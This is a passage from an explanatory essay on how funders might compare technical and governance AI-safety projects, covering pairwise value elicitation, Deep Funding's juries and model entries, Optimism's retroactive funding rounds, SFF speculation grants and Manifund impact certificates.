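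The method of combining answers also affected the results. Sempere picked a reference work and averaged over every steadily rising or falling chain of comparisons that led to it. For T, G and H, this method puts T at 3.2 times G when H is the reference and 5 times G when G is the reference. The least-squares fit above gives 3.7 with either reference. Ryan Carey, a commenter, suggested such a fit, and Jonas Moss set out a statistical model for Sempere's data in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*.

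The second experiment is closer to the choice between T and G. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (Sempere, 2022), six researchers, four of them from the first experiment, valued nine grants. Most of the grants were for technical work, but one funded research on the global politics of AI by the Oxford group that became GovAI, and another funded a seminar series on AI policy at the Wilson Center in Washington. The grants were four years old, so the participants knew something about the results.

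Sempere specified the question more tightly this time, asking participants to estimate the difference each grant had made, judged with hindsight, and to give a range. He asked in two ways, through the app and through a tree. In the tree, participants compared each grant with others in its category and then each category with a year's work by Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher.

In 19 of 45 cases, the 90 per cent ranges that the same person gave for a grant using the two methods did not overlap. So haste and vague instructions don't fully explain the disagreement in the first experiment.

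Participants then saw their two sets of estimates side by side and gave a best guess. One participant assigned the Oxford grant 71 per cent of the combined value of all nine grants, 3.3 times as much as the next most valuable grant. About a month after the first estimates, the group talked for an hour and everyone estimated again. The new ranges mostly overlapped. For one grant, the narrowest of the six ranges was 48 to 90, the widest was 0.1 to 1,000, and another was −16 to 54.

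All six ranges overlap, but only between 48 and 54, and the widest would overlap with almost any estimate. The earlier and later estimates are also hard to compare, because participants gave means before the discussion and medians after it. Sempere treats the convergence as weak evidence of accuracy. Participants may have converged because they learned the same facts or because they deferred to whoever spoke most confidently. He suggested having a separate group value the same grants independently, which would help distinguish these explanations.

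The whole exercise took between 20 and 40 hours of people's time, or very roughly three to five hours per grant. Sempere recommends it only for quick evaluations and for finding disagreements. For important decisions, he prefers to estimate each step by which a project might do good. He tried this for GovAI, multiplying guesses about whether artificial general intelligence would arrive before 2030, whether it would be built in Britain and by DeepMind, and how much GovAI would improve the odds of it going well. He calculated a reduction in existential risk of 0.081 percentage points, but his inputs give 0.16. Readers can find this error because he wrote out the steps, which they couldn't do if he had only given an answer like "five times".

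### Storing a range for every pair

Giving each project its own range of values can also hide how the projects compare. Suppose an evaluator measures value in units of catastrophic risk reduction, and gives T a range of 1 to 100 and U, a better-run version of the same project, a range of 2 to 200. The evaluator is certain that U is twice as good as T, and is unsure about the value of both for the same reason, which is that interpretability may never help an auditor. A reader who sees only the ranges, which overlap almost completely, might think the choice is close to a toss-up.

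QURI proposed storing the comparisons themselves. A relative value function, described in *Relative value functions*, is a short program that takes the names of any two items and returns a probability distribution for the ratio of their values:

```
fn(id1, id2) => distribution
```

The evaluator doesn't have to compare every pair. Suppose they think U is worth 2 to 3 times as much as T, and T is worth 0.2 to 20 times as much as G. If the two errors are independent, the program can calculate that U is worth roughly 0.5 to 50 times as much as G. The comparison between the two technical projects stays precise even though the comparison of either one with the governance project is very uncertain.

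As a comment on *Relative value functions* explains, an evaluator can make narrow comparisons within each type of project, then one difficult, uncertain comparison between the types, and calculate all the others from these. But if T is the only link between a hundred technical projects and a hundred governance projects, 10,000 ratios depend on one judgement. If that judgement is ten times too high, all of those ratios will be too, and no contradiction in the table will reveal the error. Having several people make several cross-type comparisons would be safer, even though this produces contradictions.

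A ratio also doesn't show whether both projects do good or both do harm. If one evaluator thinks T does 10 units of good and G does 5, and another thinks they do 10 and 5 units of harm, both will report a ratio of two. QURI addresses this by storing the pair of values instead of the quotient, which keeps the signs. Negative values also stopped the geometric mean from working in Sempere's second experiment.

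### Deep Funding: jurors compare a few pairs and models do the rest

The largest later test is Deep Funding, which divides grants among the thousands of open-source code repositories that the cryptocurrency network Ethereum relies on. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, provided the idea and the first money. Because no jury could compare all the repositories, jurors compare some pairs, and contestants submit models that assign a weight to every repository. *Distilled human judgment* explains that the organisers rank the models by a version of least-squares error against the jurors' ratios and combine the most accurate models to set the final weights. Buterin committed more than $170,000 for distribution this way.

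For example, one model might assign T, G and H weights of 75, 20 and 5 per cent, and another 60, 30 and 10. Against the answers of 5, 4 and 8, the squared errors in logarithms add up to 0.48 for the first model and 1.01 for the second, so the first scores better.

Paying out in proportion to weights works better for rewarding existing software than for funding proposals with budgets. Splitting $600,000 in proportion to the fitted values for T, G and H would give them about $440,000, $119,000 and $41,000, and none of the three could go ahead as planned.

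Between December 2024 and March 2025, about 50 jurors made 611 comparisons, saying which of two projects mattered more and by what multiple. According to the *deepfunding jury analysis* (2025), when two jurors judged the same pair of Ethereum's direct dependencies, they agreed on the winner 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance, though there were only 60 such pairs. For the more varied software further down the chain, they agreed 89 per cent of the time, on 28 pairs. Jurors who thought for longer didn't reach noticeably different verdicts on the direct dependencies, but they tended to give smaller multiples for the software further down the chain.

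The jurors' multiples were less reliable than their choices. Allan Niemerg, who later rebuilt the jurors' app, reports in *Lessons from Building Verdict* that the median answer was 5 but the median ratio on the fitted scale was only 1.8. He concludes that jurors exaggerated differences by a factor of about three. They may have, but disagreement about which project is better also lowers the fitted ratio. Suppose every juror says "five times", with 72 per cent favouring one project and 28 per cent the other. Two jurors picked at random would then disagree 40 per cent of the time, the rate Niemerg found, and the geometric mean of all the answers would be 2.0. Disagreement alone could therefore explain most of the gap between 5 and 1.8.

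A single careless answer could still greatly distort how the money was divided. One juror rated Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing in it. After fitting, Solidity was due about a quarter of the money. The app never showed jurors how an answer changed the allocation, so nobody knows whether this juror intended that result.

The organisers have considered asking only which project is better. That would remove the 999s, but also most of the information about how much better it is. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* gives two further reasons for keeping the multiple: without it, money tends to spread evenly, and a team can gain by splitting its work into several repositories.

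By late 2025 the organisers had used a winning model, one of 30 entries, to divide money among 45 repositories. They ran a prediction market on the jurors' answers alongside it. *Deep Funding*, by Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, had proposed such a market, in which traders bet on what a jury would say and jurors settle the bets through spot checks. In the organisers' market, of ten model builders who received a subsidy to trade, five made a profit and three made a small loss.

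The next round had $350,000 for 98 repositories, with market prices determining each one's share. At their last full update, the organisers had about 500 judgements from 50 people and only $1,500 in trades. They planned to settle the market and set the final amounts after the following round of Gitcoin, the grants programme that hosts it.

Traders in this system lose money if they predict carelessly. Jurors neither earn nor lose money, and the only consequence of a careless judgement is that a committee of three may reject an answer with a weak rationale. Niemerg found that about 20 people finished the task after a public launch that Buterin reposted, and that the best data came from an organiser sitting down with one maintainer at a time. He now recommends requiring a project to supply a juror before it can receive money. In AI safety, this would put T's staff, who know T very well but want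 it to win, on the panel that compares T with G.

David Gasquez, a contestant, objects more fundamentally in *Deep Funding* that nothing in the process tests whether the final weights are any good. He adds that if the jurors' comparisons already connect all the projects, they could be used to set the payments directly. He seems right for 45 repositories, which form only 990 pairs. Models become useful when the pool is too large for a jury to cover with repeated comparisons. The roughly 200 applications in the S-process's 2026 round form about 19,900 pairs. About 199 comparisons could connect them all, but with so few, there would be no conflicts to show which answers were wrong.

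### Language models as jurors

The same contests tested whether language models can make the comparisons. *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* describes an entry that gave nine models search tools and asked them to compare pairs of repositories by their contribution to Ethereum. Their 612 comparisons predicted the human jurors' judgments well enough to help the entry lead the public leaderboard for a time.

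Niemerg had less success when he asked a model to imitate the ten most active jurors. The simulated jurors tended to choose whichever project came first alphabetically, and they defaulted to round multiples such as five regardless of the projects. People may share the second habit, since the median human answer was also five. He fixed the problem by giving the model a ratio calculated from an existing ranking and telling it to disagree with that ratio less than 10 per cent of the time. The resulting explanations helped jurors, but the model was now mostly justifying a number it had been given.

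One could detect the first bias by asking every question twice, the second time with T and G in reverse order. An evaluator who says T is five times as valuable as G should also say G is a fifth as valuable as T.

A harder problem arises when people see the machine's answer before giving their own. The new app shows jurors a suggested winner and how many times more valuable it is. It also fills in weights for all of a repository's dependencies, which maintainers then correct, typically changing four to seven. Maintainers said the machine nearly always identified the most important dependencies, though they had its list in front of them. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, the contestant Anas relied in 2026 on the pre-filled weights as the best single predictor of the jury, reasoning that most jurors would edit only a few. If he was right, the contest partly rewards models for matching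 another model. Another contestant in the same source found the jurors' own signal even sparser and weaker than the year before.

Good scores in these contests also show only that a model can predict jurors' answers. The repositories are established and have public records of who uses them, while T and G are still plans. Applicants could also tailor their proposals to a language model if they knew one would compare them. A cautious funder might use a model to find pairs where its answer differs greatly from the panel's, then ask panelists to reconsider those pairs, provided they had written down their own answers first.

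### Comparing a technical project with a governance project

Deep Funding's jurors agreed more often about the more varied software, but those projects varied mostly in importance, from critical libraries to minor conveniences. People agree when one of two projects is obviously trivial, so the result doesn't show that different kinds of projects are easy to compare. T and G differ in kind and may be close in value, which makes them harder to compare.

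Sempere's second experiment provides a little direct evidence. Among one participant's 20 raw answers, nine compared two technical grants and seven compared a technical grant with a governance grant. In both groups, the top of the typical range was ten times the bottom, but the three widest ranges were all for comparisons between technical and governance grants. The widest put the value of a scholarship for two alignment researchers at between 0.01 and 10 times that of the Oxford governance grant. The participant explained that the scholars' work seemed harder to replace, but the Oxford group was doing more work.

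The same answers contain a real example of the T, G and H conflict. This participant valued a fellowship for technical researchers at 100 to 1,000 times a grant to Ought, a technical research group, and the Oxford grant at 20 to 50 times the fellowship. Even the low ends of those ranges make the Oxford grant 2,000 times as valuable as Ought's, but when the participant compared the two directly, the answer was 100 to 1,000 times. One person's answers can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that people will give a number when asked to compare technical and governance work, and that the number will look more precise than their knowledge justifies.

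Fitting a scale to a whole panel can hide disagreement among its evaluators. Suppose six of ten evaluators say that T is worth ten times as much as G, and the other four say that G is worth ten times as much as T. The geometric mean puts T at 1.6 times G, just above the threshold of 1.5. A panel in which all ten say 1.6 would produce the same fit, even though its members think the choice hardly matters. Everyone on the first panel thinks it matters enormously, and a funder would gain a great deal by finding out which group is right.

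*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) demonstrates a similar problem for LMArena, a website that ranks chatbots using users' votes between pairs of them. LMArena's standard model gives each chatbot a strength and predicts votes from these strengths. The paper constructs two populations of voters. In the first, 60 per cent share one ranking and 40 per cent hold the opposite ranking. In the second, opinions are thoroughly mixed. Both populations produce the same pairwise results, and therefore the same scale.

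The votes in that example are identical, so looking at them more closely wouldn't help unless the analyst knew who cast each one. With a panel of only ten grant evaluators, a funder could keep that record. Each evaluator's ratio for T and G would fit on one line, so the funder could read them all before looking at the average.

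## Retroactive funding: judging projects after their results are known

S-process recommenders have to guess what Project T and Project G will achieve, but a retroactive funder can wait and see.

The case for retroactive funding starts from the claim in Optimism's *How Retro Funding Works* that people agree more easily about what was useful than about what will be useful. Optimism, a cryptocurrency network built on Ethereum, has tried this kind of funding on a large scale. If the funder also promises in advance to pay for useful results, anyone who can recognise a good plan has a reason to finance it now in return for a share of the later payment. The funder then only has to value finished work, while early backers do the forecasting and lose their own money when they are wrong.

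Suppose backers want a return of 10 per cent a year. They think T has a 50 per cent chance of producing a working tool within a year, and G has a 20 per cent chance of its rules becoming law after four years. They will put up T's $600,000 if the payment for a working tool is at least $1.32 million, and G's $400,000 if the payment for a law is at least $2.93 million. If the funder has promised $2 million for either result, the backers will fund T but not G, and the funder doesn't have to read either proposal.

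Each step of the argument can fail. Results may stay unclear after the work ends. Auditors could use T's tool for years without learning whether it would catch a model that was really hiding something. *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding* (dwddao, sejalrekhan97 and colleagues) reports that after six years of funding experiments on Ethereum, it is still hard to judge how large a past effect was, what caused it, and how it compares with the effect of a different kind of project.

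Backers may also doubt that the funder will keep its promise. If they think the funder has a one in five chance of dropping the programme each year, they need $1.65 million for T and $7.15 million for G. This raises T's price by a quarter and more than doubles G's, because the funder has to keep its promise to G for four years.

Finally, the funder may pay for work that would have happened anyway. If a grant already covered all of T's costs, the reward leads to more research only if it encourages future teams. The finished tool looks the same whether or not the promise of a reward prompted the work, so valuing the tool doesn't show what the promise achieved.

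A retroactive funder also can't fine anyone for a harmful project. It can only refuse to pay for it. In the earlier example, a higher risk of harm lowered G's expected value from 2.6 to −1, but it wouldn't change the reward backers expect.

### Optimism's rounds

Optimism has run the largest test of retroactive funding, setting aside 859 million OP tokens, a fifth of the total supply, to reward work that had helped its network. *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (Briman, Talmon and colleagues, 2025) puts the total for the first four rounds at more than $100 million. All this evidence comes from software and the community around it, not from AI safety.

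The voters were trusted community members known as badgeholders. There were 22 in the first round and 146 in the third.

| Round | Paid out | Projects paid | What voters judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (late 2021) | $1 million | 58 | Contributions of every kind |
| 2 (early 2023) | 10 million OP | 195 | Infrastructure, tools and education |
| 3 (late 2023) | 30 million OP | 501 | Contributions of every kind |
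| 4 (mid-2024) | 10 million OP | 230 | Metrics for applications running on the network |
| 5 (late 2024) | 8 million OP | 79 | Core software, with each voter assigned one category |

Vitalik Buterin, who later provided the idea for Deep Funding, assessed the first round in *Review of Optimism retro funding round 1* (2021). He thought the top recipients were somewhat better than those of a comparable programme that let the public vote. But every major winner was a technology project, although the rules allowed other kinds.

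His example was a website that translates technical articles into Chinese. To judge it, a voter had to read Chinese, know the Chinese Ethereum community and understand what non-technical readers need, and basically none of the voters could do all three. Adding specialists from more countries would leave each project with perhaps one to five competent judges. The other voters couldn't abstain, because leaving a project blank counted as a vote to give it nothing. G would face the same problem with a panel of machine-learning researchers.

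The payments in Round 1 also understated differences. The top project received exactly three times as much as the 25th, partly because the voting rule added up the square roots of the credits each voter assigned. If every voter gives T 90 credits and G 10, T has nine times the credits but gets only three times the money. Buterin suggested squaring the totals, which would restore the ratio of nine here.

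Later rounds used other rules. For Round 2, Briman and colleagues describe an average of the votes, while *RetroPGF/RF Evolution & Numbers*, a compilation by community members, describes a median. An average rewards exaggeration. If nine voters want T to get 40 per cent of the money and a tenth wants it to get 60, an honest vote from the tenth raises the average to 42, but a vote for 100 raises it to 46. The median would stay at 40 in both cases. But the projects' medians rarely add up to the whole budget, so the organisers have to rescale them, which makes strategic voting worthwhile again. Briman and colleagues found that voters could gain by misreporting under the rules of all four rounds.

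Voters also disagreed about what the money was for. One question after Round 1 was whether projects with other income should get less. In an ordinary grant round they should, because the next dollar does less for them. A retroactive round rewards past work to encourage future work, which suggests ignoring need. Buterin gave an example that favours considering need a little, in which a developer has a 50 per cent chance of a reward and a 30 per cent chance of succeeding some other way. If rewards go only to people without other success, the developer has a 20 per cent chance of ending up with nothing, compared with 35 per cent if rewards are independent of other success. But an investor with small stakes in many projects wouldn't care about this difference, and checking need would encourage projects to hide their wealth.

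Optimism's official retrospective, *Retro Funding 4*, reports that some voters in Round 4 still wanted to give extra to projects that were needy or just starting. One voter might therefore have been rating past results while another was rating the value of giving a project another dollar.

### Why the rounds became narrower

In Round 3, voters had to divide tokens among more than 600 projects, and a project needed 17 votes to receive anything. Voters spent an average of 16 hours voting, or about a minute and a half per project. Projects reported their own metrics, which weren't comparable, and borderline projects campaigned to reach 17 votes.

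Optimism then announced in *Retro Funding* that each remaining round of 2024 would reward one kind of work. It said it made this change because voters found it hard to compare the impact of such different applications and builders couldn't predict what would earn a reward.

Round 4 relied least on judging individual projects. Voters chose how much weight to give each of 16 metrics, such as the number of new users a project attracted, and a formula calculated the payments. Voting took an average of two hours, and 71 per cent of the voters surveyed thought the results were more accurate than those of individual reviews. However, there was no independent record of the projects' true value to check the results against, so the survey measured voters' satisfaction.

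The metrics still required judgement. Some used a logarithmic scale, which voters didn't fully understand. In the retrospective's example, a project with 1,000 transactions earns half as much as one with 10,000. That is the ratio if 100 transactions score zero on the scale. If one transaction scores zero, the smaller project earns three-quarters as much. The choice of which count scores zero therefore changes the ratio, just as it does with scores out of ten.

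Basic facts were also hard to establish. Voters could add a bonus for open-source projects, but an audit of the 94 projects that qualified found 20 problems, such as conflicting licences or missing code. Some artists had created their work through other companies' platforms, and the data credited the platforms instead. Two platforms, Zora and Sound.xyz, passed part of their rewards on to artists.

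Round 5 returned to judging projects, but each voter saw only 20 to 30 from a single category. The payments were very even, and voters thought the best projects had received too little. Carl Cervone, a co-founder of the analysis group Open Source Observer, gives a likely explanation, written from memory, in the comments on *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding*. Many voters gave 1 or 2 per cent to every project that had done some good, and few gave any project more than 10 per cent. A small project therefore ended up with 1 or 2 per cent and a large one with perhaps 3 to 5. The large project could probably have got 5 to 10 per cent by applying as five separate projects, so a team that builds one complete tool can receive less than a team that submits its modules separately.

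Voters struggled to compare unlike projects in Round 3, but that round also had too many applications, unchecked data and a rule that encouraged campaigning. The narrower rounds changed several of these things at once, so the narrowing doesn't show whether voters could compare unlike projects under better conditions. Round 5 suggests that differences between projects weren't the whole problem, since its voters still spread the money too evenly among similar projects. Cervone concludes that people are good at saying which of two projects is more valuable and bad at saying how much more, which is close to what the Deep Funding jury data suggest.

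Expertise also affected the votes in Round 5, where the guest experts Optimism invited chose quite different projects and amounts from the non-experts. According to Cervone's notes, about 80 per cent of survey respondents preferred the experts' allocation after seeing both. A better test of whether voters can compare unlike projects would give a few well-informed voters a short, mixed list with reliable data. Round 1 had the shortest mixed list, but its voters weren't well informed about every project on it, as Buterin's example shows.

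Even with narrow rounds, someone still had to compare different kinds of work to decide that applications would get 10 million OP and core software 8 million. Optimism planned for its foundation to choose the scope of the first several rounds and to hand these decisions to the voters later. Until then, the foundation had to make the same kind of comparison as a donor who sets budgets for technical and governance programmes.

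### Whether the promise drew early work, and whether it held

The first round paid for work done before there was any formal incentive, so it could only encourage later work. The evidence from Round 4 is less clear. Three-quarters of the projects were applying for the first time, and 41 per cent of the recipients surveyed said they hadn't applied before because they didn't know the programme rewarded their kind of work. Some may have learned of it in time to change their plans, but many were probably building their software anyway, since most had paying users to attract.

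Cervone, whose group had advised Optimism since Round 2, wrote during Round 6 that the data didn't yet show that retroactive funding produced better outcomes. In 2025, Optimism's Budget Board recommended cutting the next budget by 69 per cent, to at most 5 million OP, in *Budget Board Proposal for Retro Funding for Season 8*. The board cited difficult economic conditions and said the programme still had to demonstrate its long-term effectiveness.

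The promise of a reward then weakened. According to *Upcoming Retro rounds and their design*, the rounds planned for 2024 had already excluded education, events and consumer tools, and with them some people who might have been counting on a reward. In July 2025, voters approved Optimism Foundation's *S8 Retro Funding Mission* (2025), which would have paid application builders up to 1.35 million OP. But *Collective Year 4 Budget Update and Year 5 Budget Outlook* (2026) reports that no new missions began after the previous season.

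Optimism's *Season 9* (2026) announced in January that retroactive funding would stop for at least 12 months, and that the foundation might propose using the reserved tokens for something else. In June, *Governance Update #12* announced an indefinite pause for the Citizens' House, whose members had voted on the rewards. By August, Optimism had committed 81.4 million OP, or 9.5 per cent of the 859 million set aside for retroactive rewards. The other 777.6 million remained reserved for that purpose, but no new payments were forecast through April 2027.

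Optimism hadn't promised to pay any particular builder, and it had good reason to question a programme whose effects it couldn't measure. But someone who began a four-year project in 2023 hoping for a reward now has no scheduled round to enter, and backers of Project G would have to consider that precedent. A donor in AI safety could make a stronger promise by putting the money in a trust with fixed rules, but those rules would have to define a good result years in advance.

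### T and G with hindsight

Software is in some ways easier to judge, because public records show who uses it. To see what changes in AI safety, suppose both projects succeed. T's tool is in use after a year. It is worth 20 units a year for five years, or 100 in total, but a rival team would have finished the same tool a year later. G's rules become law after four years. The law is also worth 100 units, and twenty groups claim credit for it.

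The simplest way to share credit is equally among all contributors. T's team built the tool alone and gets 100, while G gets 5. If the funder would pay $10 million for the law, G's share is $500,000, far below the $2.93 million its backers needed. Equal shares also encourage groups to split. G could become two organisations, claim two shares out of 21 and nearly double its payment, much like the large projects in Round 5.

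Under another rule, the funder pays for the difference each project made. T made its tool available a year early, which is worth 20 units. For G, the funder has to estimate how likely the law was to pass without G. If the chance was 10 per cent without G and 20 per cent with it, out of 100 similar bills, 20 would pass with G's help and 10 of those would have passed anyway. G was therefore necessary for half the successes, so when one bill passes, the funder should credit G with half the law's value, or 50 units.

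This rule gives backers the right incentive. G had a 20 per cent chance of earning 50 units, so its expected reward is 10, which equals the value it adds by raising the chance of a law worth 100 by ten percentage points. T's expected reward is also 10, because it had an even chance of being worth 20. But to apply the rule, the funder needs to know the law's chances of passing with and without G. A forecaster would have needed the same two probabilities at the start, and seeing the law pass doesn't reveal them.

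Knowing the result may even make these chances harder to estimate. People who know an outcome tend to remember it as having been likely all along, which psychologists call hindsight bias. If the funder now believes the law had a 50 per cent chance of passing without G and 60 per cent with it, the share of successes that needed G falls from a half to a sixth, and G's credit falls from 50 to 17. Hindsight can also distort T's credit if a method that took a year to find now seems obvious, but the funder can at least check that impression against the rival team's progress.

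G's bill might also fail for reasons unrelated to its quality, such as an early election. A funder who pays for results then gives G nothing. A third rule would pay for the value a sensible evaluator would have expected at the start, whatever happened afterwards:

| | Equal shares | Difference made | Value expected at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| T's tool is in use | 100 | 20 | 10 |
| G's bill becomes law | 5 | 50 | 10 |
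| G's bill fails | 0 | 0 | 10 |

When both projects succeed, T is worth 20 times as much as G under the first rule, two-fifths as much under the second, and the same amount under the third. The third rule removes the effect of luck and can subtract the harm a reckless plan might have done, but it requires the funder to judge plans, which retroactive funding was supposed to avoid.

Paying nothing for an unlucky failure can be reasonable if successes earn enough for backers to make up their losses across many projects. That is harder with legislation, because bills often fail together. Someone who backs ten independent projects like G has an 11 per cent chance of earning nothing. If all ten are bills before the same legislature and would pass or fail together, the chance is 80 per cent. Technical projects can also fail together, for instance if a new kind of AI model makes several methods obsolete,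 but T's backers would usually find out sooner.

### Speculation grants settle before the results arrive

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a faster alternative to waiting four years. About 40 people, called Speculators, make early grants from individual budgets, and those grants are then evaluated in the next S-process round. Speculators whose grants are valued highly get larger budgets for future grants. The fund calls the claims it settles this way "impact futures".

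Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*, last updated in February 2025, puts the Speculators' combined budgets at about $20 million, up from an initial $4 million. A typical budget is $400,000. The money comes from Tallinn, and Speculators don't own it. They can approve a grant as soon as a week after an application arrives. The fund subtracts the grant from the amount recommended for the same applicant in the next round, but doesn't ask for money back if that amount is smaller than the grant.

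The page explains settlement with the example of a Speculator named Alice, who has $200,000 and grants $50,000 of it to a charity. A special run of the simulation measures how much the round's recommenders value those dollars compared with the most valuable dollar granted in the round. If they value the $50,000 as much as $33,000 of those most valuable dollars, the grant scores 33,000. Tallinn chooses a total amount for settling all the Speculators' grants, and the fund divides it in proportion to the grants' scores. In the example he chooses three times the total score, so Alice gets $99,000 and her budget rises from $150,000 to $249,000.

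The same calculation works for T and G. Suppose two Speculators each start with $400,000. One grants $100,000 to T and the other grants $100,000 to G. For simplicity, Recommender A is the only recommender in the next round and has enough money to fund both projects. A values T's first $100,000 at an average of 9.17 per dollar and G's at 3.5, compared with 10 for the best dollar in the round. Tallinn sets the settlement budget at $200,000, the same as the total the two Speculators granted.

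| | Grant to T | Grant to G |
|---|---|---|
| Amount granted | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Score | 91,667 | 35,000 |
| Settlement | $144,737 | $55,263 |
| Speculator's new budget | $444,737 | $355,263 |

Although A thinks G is worth funding, the Speculator who chose G loses about $45,000 of budget because settlement measures each grant against the others. If G's grant had been the only one and Tallinn had set the settlement budget at $100,000, the Speculator would have broken even.

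Unlike Optimism's narrower rounds, this procedure puts technical and governance projects on one scale, because the same recommenders' curves determine both settlements. Any distortion in those curves therefore also distorts the settlements. If A entered 400 and 4 for the first dollars instead of compressing them to 10 and 4, G's settlement would fall from $55,263 to about $1,900. Recommenders who keep their numbers close together thus protect Speculators who make ordinary grants and reduce the reward for finding an exceptional one.

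The procedure also isn't retroactive funding in the full sense. The next round usually takes place within months, before G's bill could pass and perhaps before T has tested its method. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says that it generally doesn't track what grantees do after a grant, so nobody adjusts a Speculator's budget years later when the results are known. Speculators therefore succeed by predicting what the next panel will think. This gives them quick feedback and discourages careless grants, but a Speculator who correctly sees value the panel misses will lose budget. The fund does let Speculators spend money on projects they expect the panel to undervalue, if they accept losing budget as a result.

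Several people, including Mowshowitz and Nate Soares, have served as both Speculators and recommenders. When someone holds both roles in a round, the fund excludes that person's valuations when settling their own grants. A Speculator can still learn colleagues' tastes and choose grants to match.

Speculators also influence the S-process before any recommender draws a curve, because a speculation grant guarantees an application entry to a round. Survival and Flourishing Fund reports that more than 95 per cent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one. Recommenders can add other applications, but rarely do. The percentage covers only applications that got in, so it doesn't show how many applications Speculators turned away, or whether they turned away governance projects more often than technical ones.

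An applicant needs the support of only one Speculator, which helps unusual projects. If each of 40 Speculators independently had a 5 per cent chance of backing G, G would have an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one supporter. In practice their decisions are not fully independent, because they read similar arguments and anticipate the same panel. The fund has no Speculators who specialise in particular rounds or tracks. In 2026 it asked Speculators to indicate whether each application they approved belonged in the Main Round or a theme round, so a Speculator's choice could determine which projects an application competed against.

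## Impact certificates: market prices as valuations

A retroactive funder pays only after the work is done, so a team needs another way to cover wages until then. Impact certificates let the team raise that money by selling investors shares in whatever the funder later pays. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Markets* explains that without investors, the funder's promise is just a prize. Selling shares also gives a project a market price before anyone knows its results, so a donor could compare Project T with Project G by looking up their prices.

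Paul Christiano and Katja Grace, who both study AI, were early advocates of impact certificates. Manifund is a nonprofit funding website that grew out of the prediction-market company Manifold, and its founders built it to make impact markets happen. Manifund's *Impact certificates* still directs readers to Christiano and Grace's essay "Why Certificates?".

### From auction to final purchase

Suppose a funder has promised $2 million for a working version of T's tool. T's team posts a proposal on Manifund with a minimum of $600,000. It offers 75 per cent of the shares and keeps 25 per cent, so it needs investors to value the whole project at $800,000 or more. Each investor bids an amount of money and a valuation:

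| Amount bid | Valuation of the whole project | Share bought |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $1,200,000 | 33.3% |
| $300,000 | $1,000,000 | 33.3% |
| $75,000 | $900,000 | 8.3% |
| $200,000 | $800,000 | none |

Manifund accepts bids from the highest valuation down until all the shares on offer are sold. The lowest successful bid sets the price, so all three winners buy at a valuation of $900,000 and T receives $675,000. If only the top two investors had bid, they would have bought 60 per cent at a valuation of $1 million, and the other 15 per cent would have gone on sale at that price. If the bids had added up to less than $600,000, T would have received nothing and the investors would have kept their money.

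Investors can resell their shares while the work goes on, so the price can rise after a promising test or fall after a bad one. When T finishes, the funder offers to buy the certificates. If it pays $2 million for all of them, the first investor's third is worth $667,000 and the team's quarter $500,000. If the tool doesn't work, the shares are worth nothing.

Only people who want to buy can affect the auction price. Someone who thinks T is worth $50,000 can't bring the price down. Manifund later tried an automated trader that would always buy or sell shares, but people still couldn't bet against a project they had no shares in. All the prices ended up too high, and Manifund suspected this restriction was the reason.

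### What the two prices measure

Suppose the funder promises $1 million for T's tool and $2.5 million for G's law. T has a 50 per cent chance of success in one year, and G has a 20 per cent chance in four years. The expected payment is $500,000 in both cases. Investors who require a 10 per cent annual return will pay about $455,000 ($500,000 ÷ 1.1) for all of T and about $342,000 ($500,000 ÷ 1.1⁴) for all of G.

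T's price is a third higher, although the funder expects to pay the same amount for each project. Neither price covers its project's budget, so both auctions would fail even if the teams sold every share.

A discount for delay makes sense if late results do less good, as they will if transformative AI arrives first. But these investors discount G because they could earn a return elsewhere while they wait, which is unrelated to when audit rules are useful. The funder could cancel this discount by paying interest. If G's award grew by 10 per cent for each of the three extra years, to $3.33 million, G's price would match T's at $455,000. Doubts about the funder have a larger effect. Without interest, the one-in-five yearly risk of withdrawal discussed earlier would cut T's price to $364,000 and G's to $140,000.

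Investors also have to predict the buyer's mistakes. If a funder is known to overrate interpretability, an investor who thinks T is useless can still profit by buying it. And if one funder buys technical results while another buys governance results, the ratio of T's price to G's partly reflects which funder is more generous. The price is a forecast of a payment, discounted for delay. It matches a project's impact only if the buyer judges well and doesn't penalise slow work.

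Buyers can also disagree about what a payment represents. For its 2024 market, Manifund quoted a rule from Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten. If a fund would have granted $20,000 to a proposal with a 50 per cent chance of success, it should pay $40,000 for the certificate if the proposal succeeds. Under this rule, a funder who would have granted T and G their full budgets pays $1.2 million if T succeeds and $2 million if G does. The expected payments are $600,000 and $400,000, which equal the budgets. Before any discount, the prices therefore reflect only the budgets each team asked for and its chance of success, even if the funder thinks T is worth ten times as much as G.

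Manifund's general explanation uses a different rule, under which a foundation pays $18,000 because it thinks the project did $18,000 worth of good. A commenter on the 2024 announcement objected that this leaves the funder no better off. If a project costs $1 and does $10 of good, a funder gains $9 by making an ordinary grant and nothing by paying $10 for the certificate. A team could also submit a deliberately weak application, cover the $1 itself and collect the $10 later. The reply was that each funder would decide how to handle such cases. This worried the commenter more, because investors could bid expecting one rule and then find that the buyer used a less generous one.

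### The 2023 market: 18 forecasting projects

Alexander and Manifold ran their first market in 2023. Alexander promised to spend at least $20,000 on successful forecasting projects, and investors funded 18 proposals. Six months later five judges, including Alexander, valued each project, and he offered to buy the certificates at the median valuation.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini-Grants Results*, investors put in $33,220. The judges' valuations came to $21,125, and only one project made a profit. Alexander and Austin Chen, who ran Manifund, then raised their offers for two projects they especially liked, bringing the total to $31,125 and the number of profitable projects to three. One of those two projects was an app for sizing bets on Manifold. The app's founder had kept 25 per cent of the shares, and investors received $6,900 for the rest, which they had bought for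 $4,000. Chen was an investor, a judge and a buyer for the app, a conflict of interest that Alexander decided to overlook because this was a trial.

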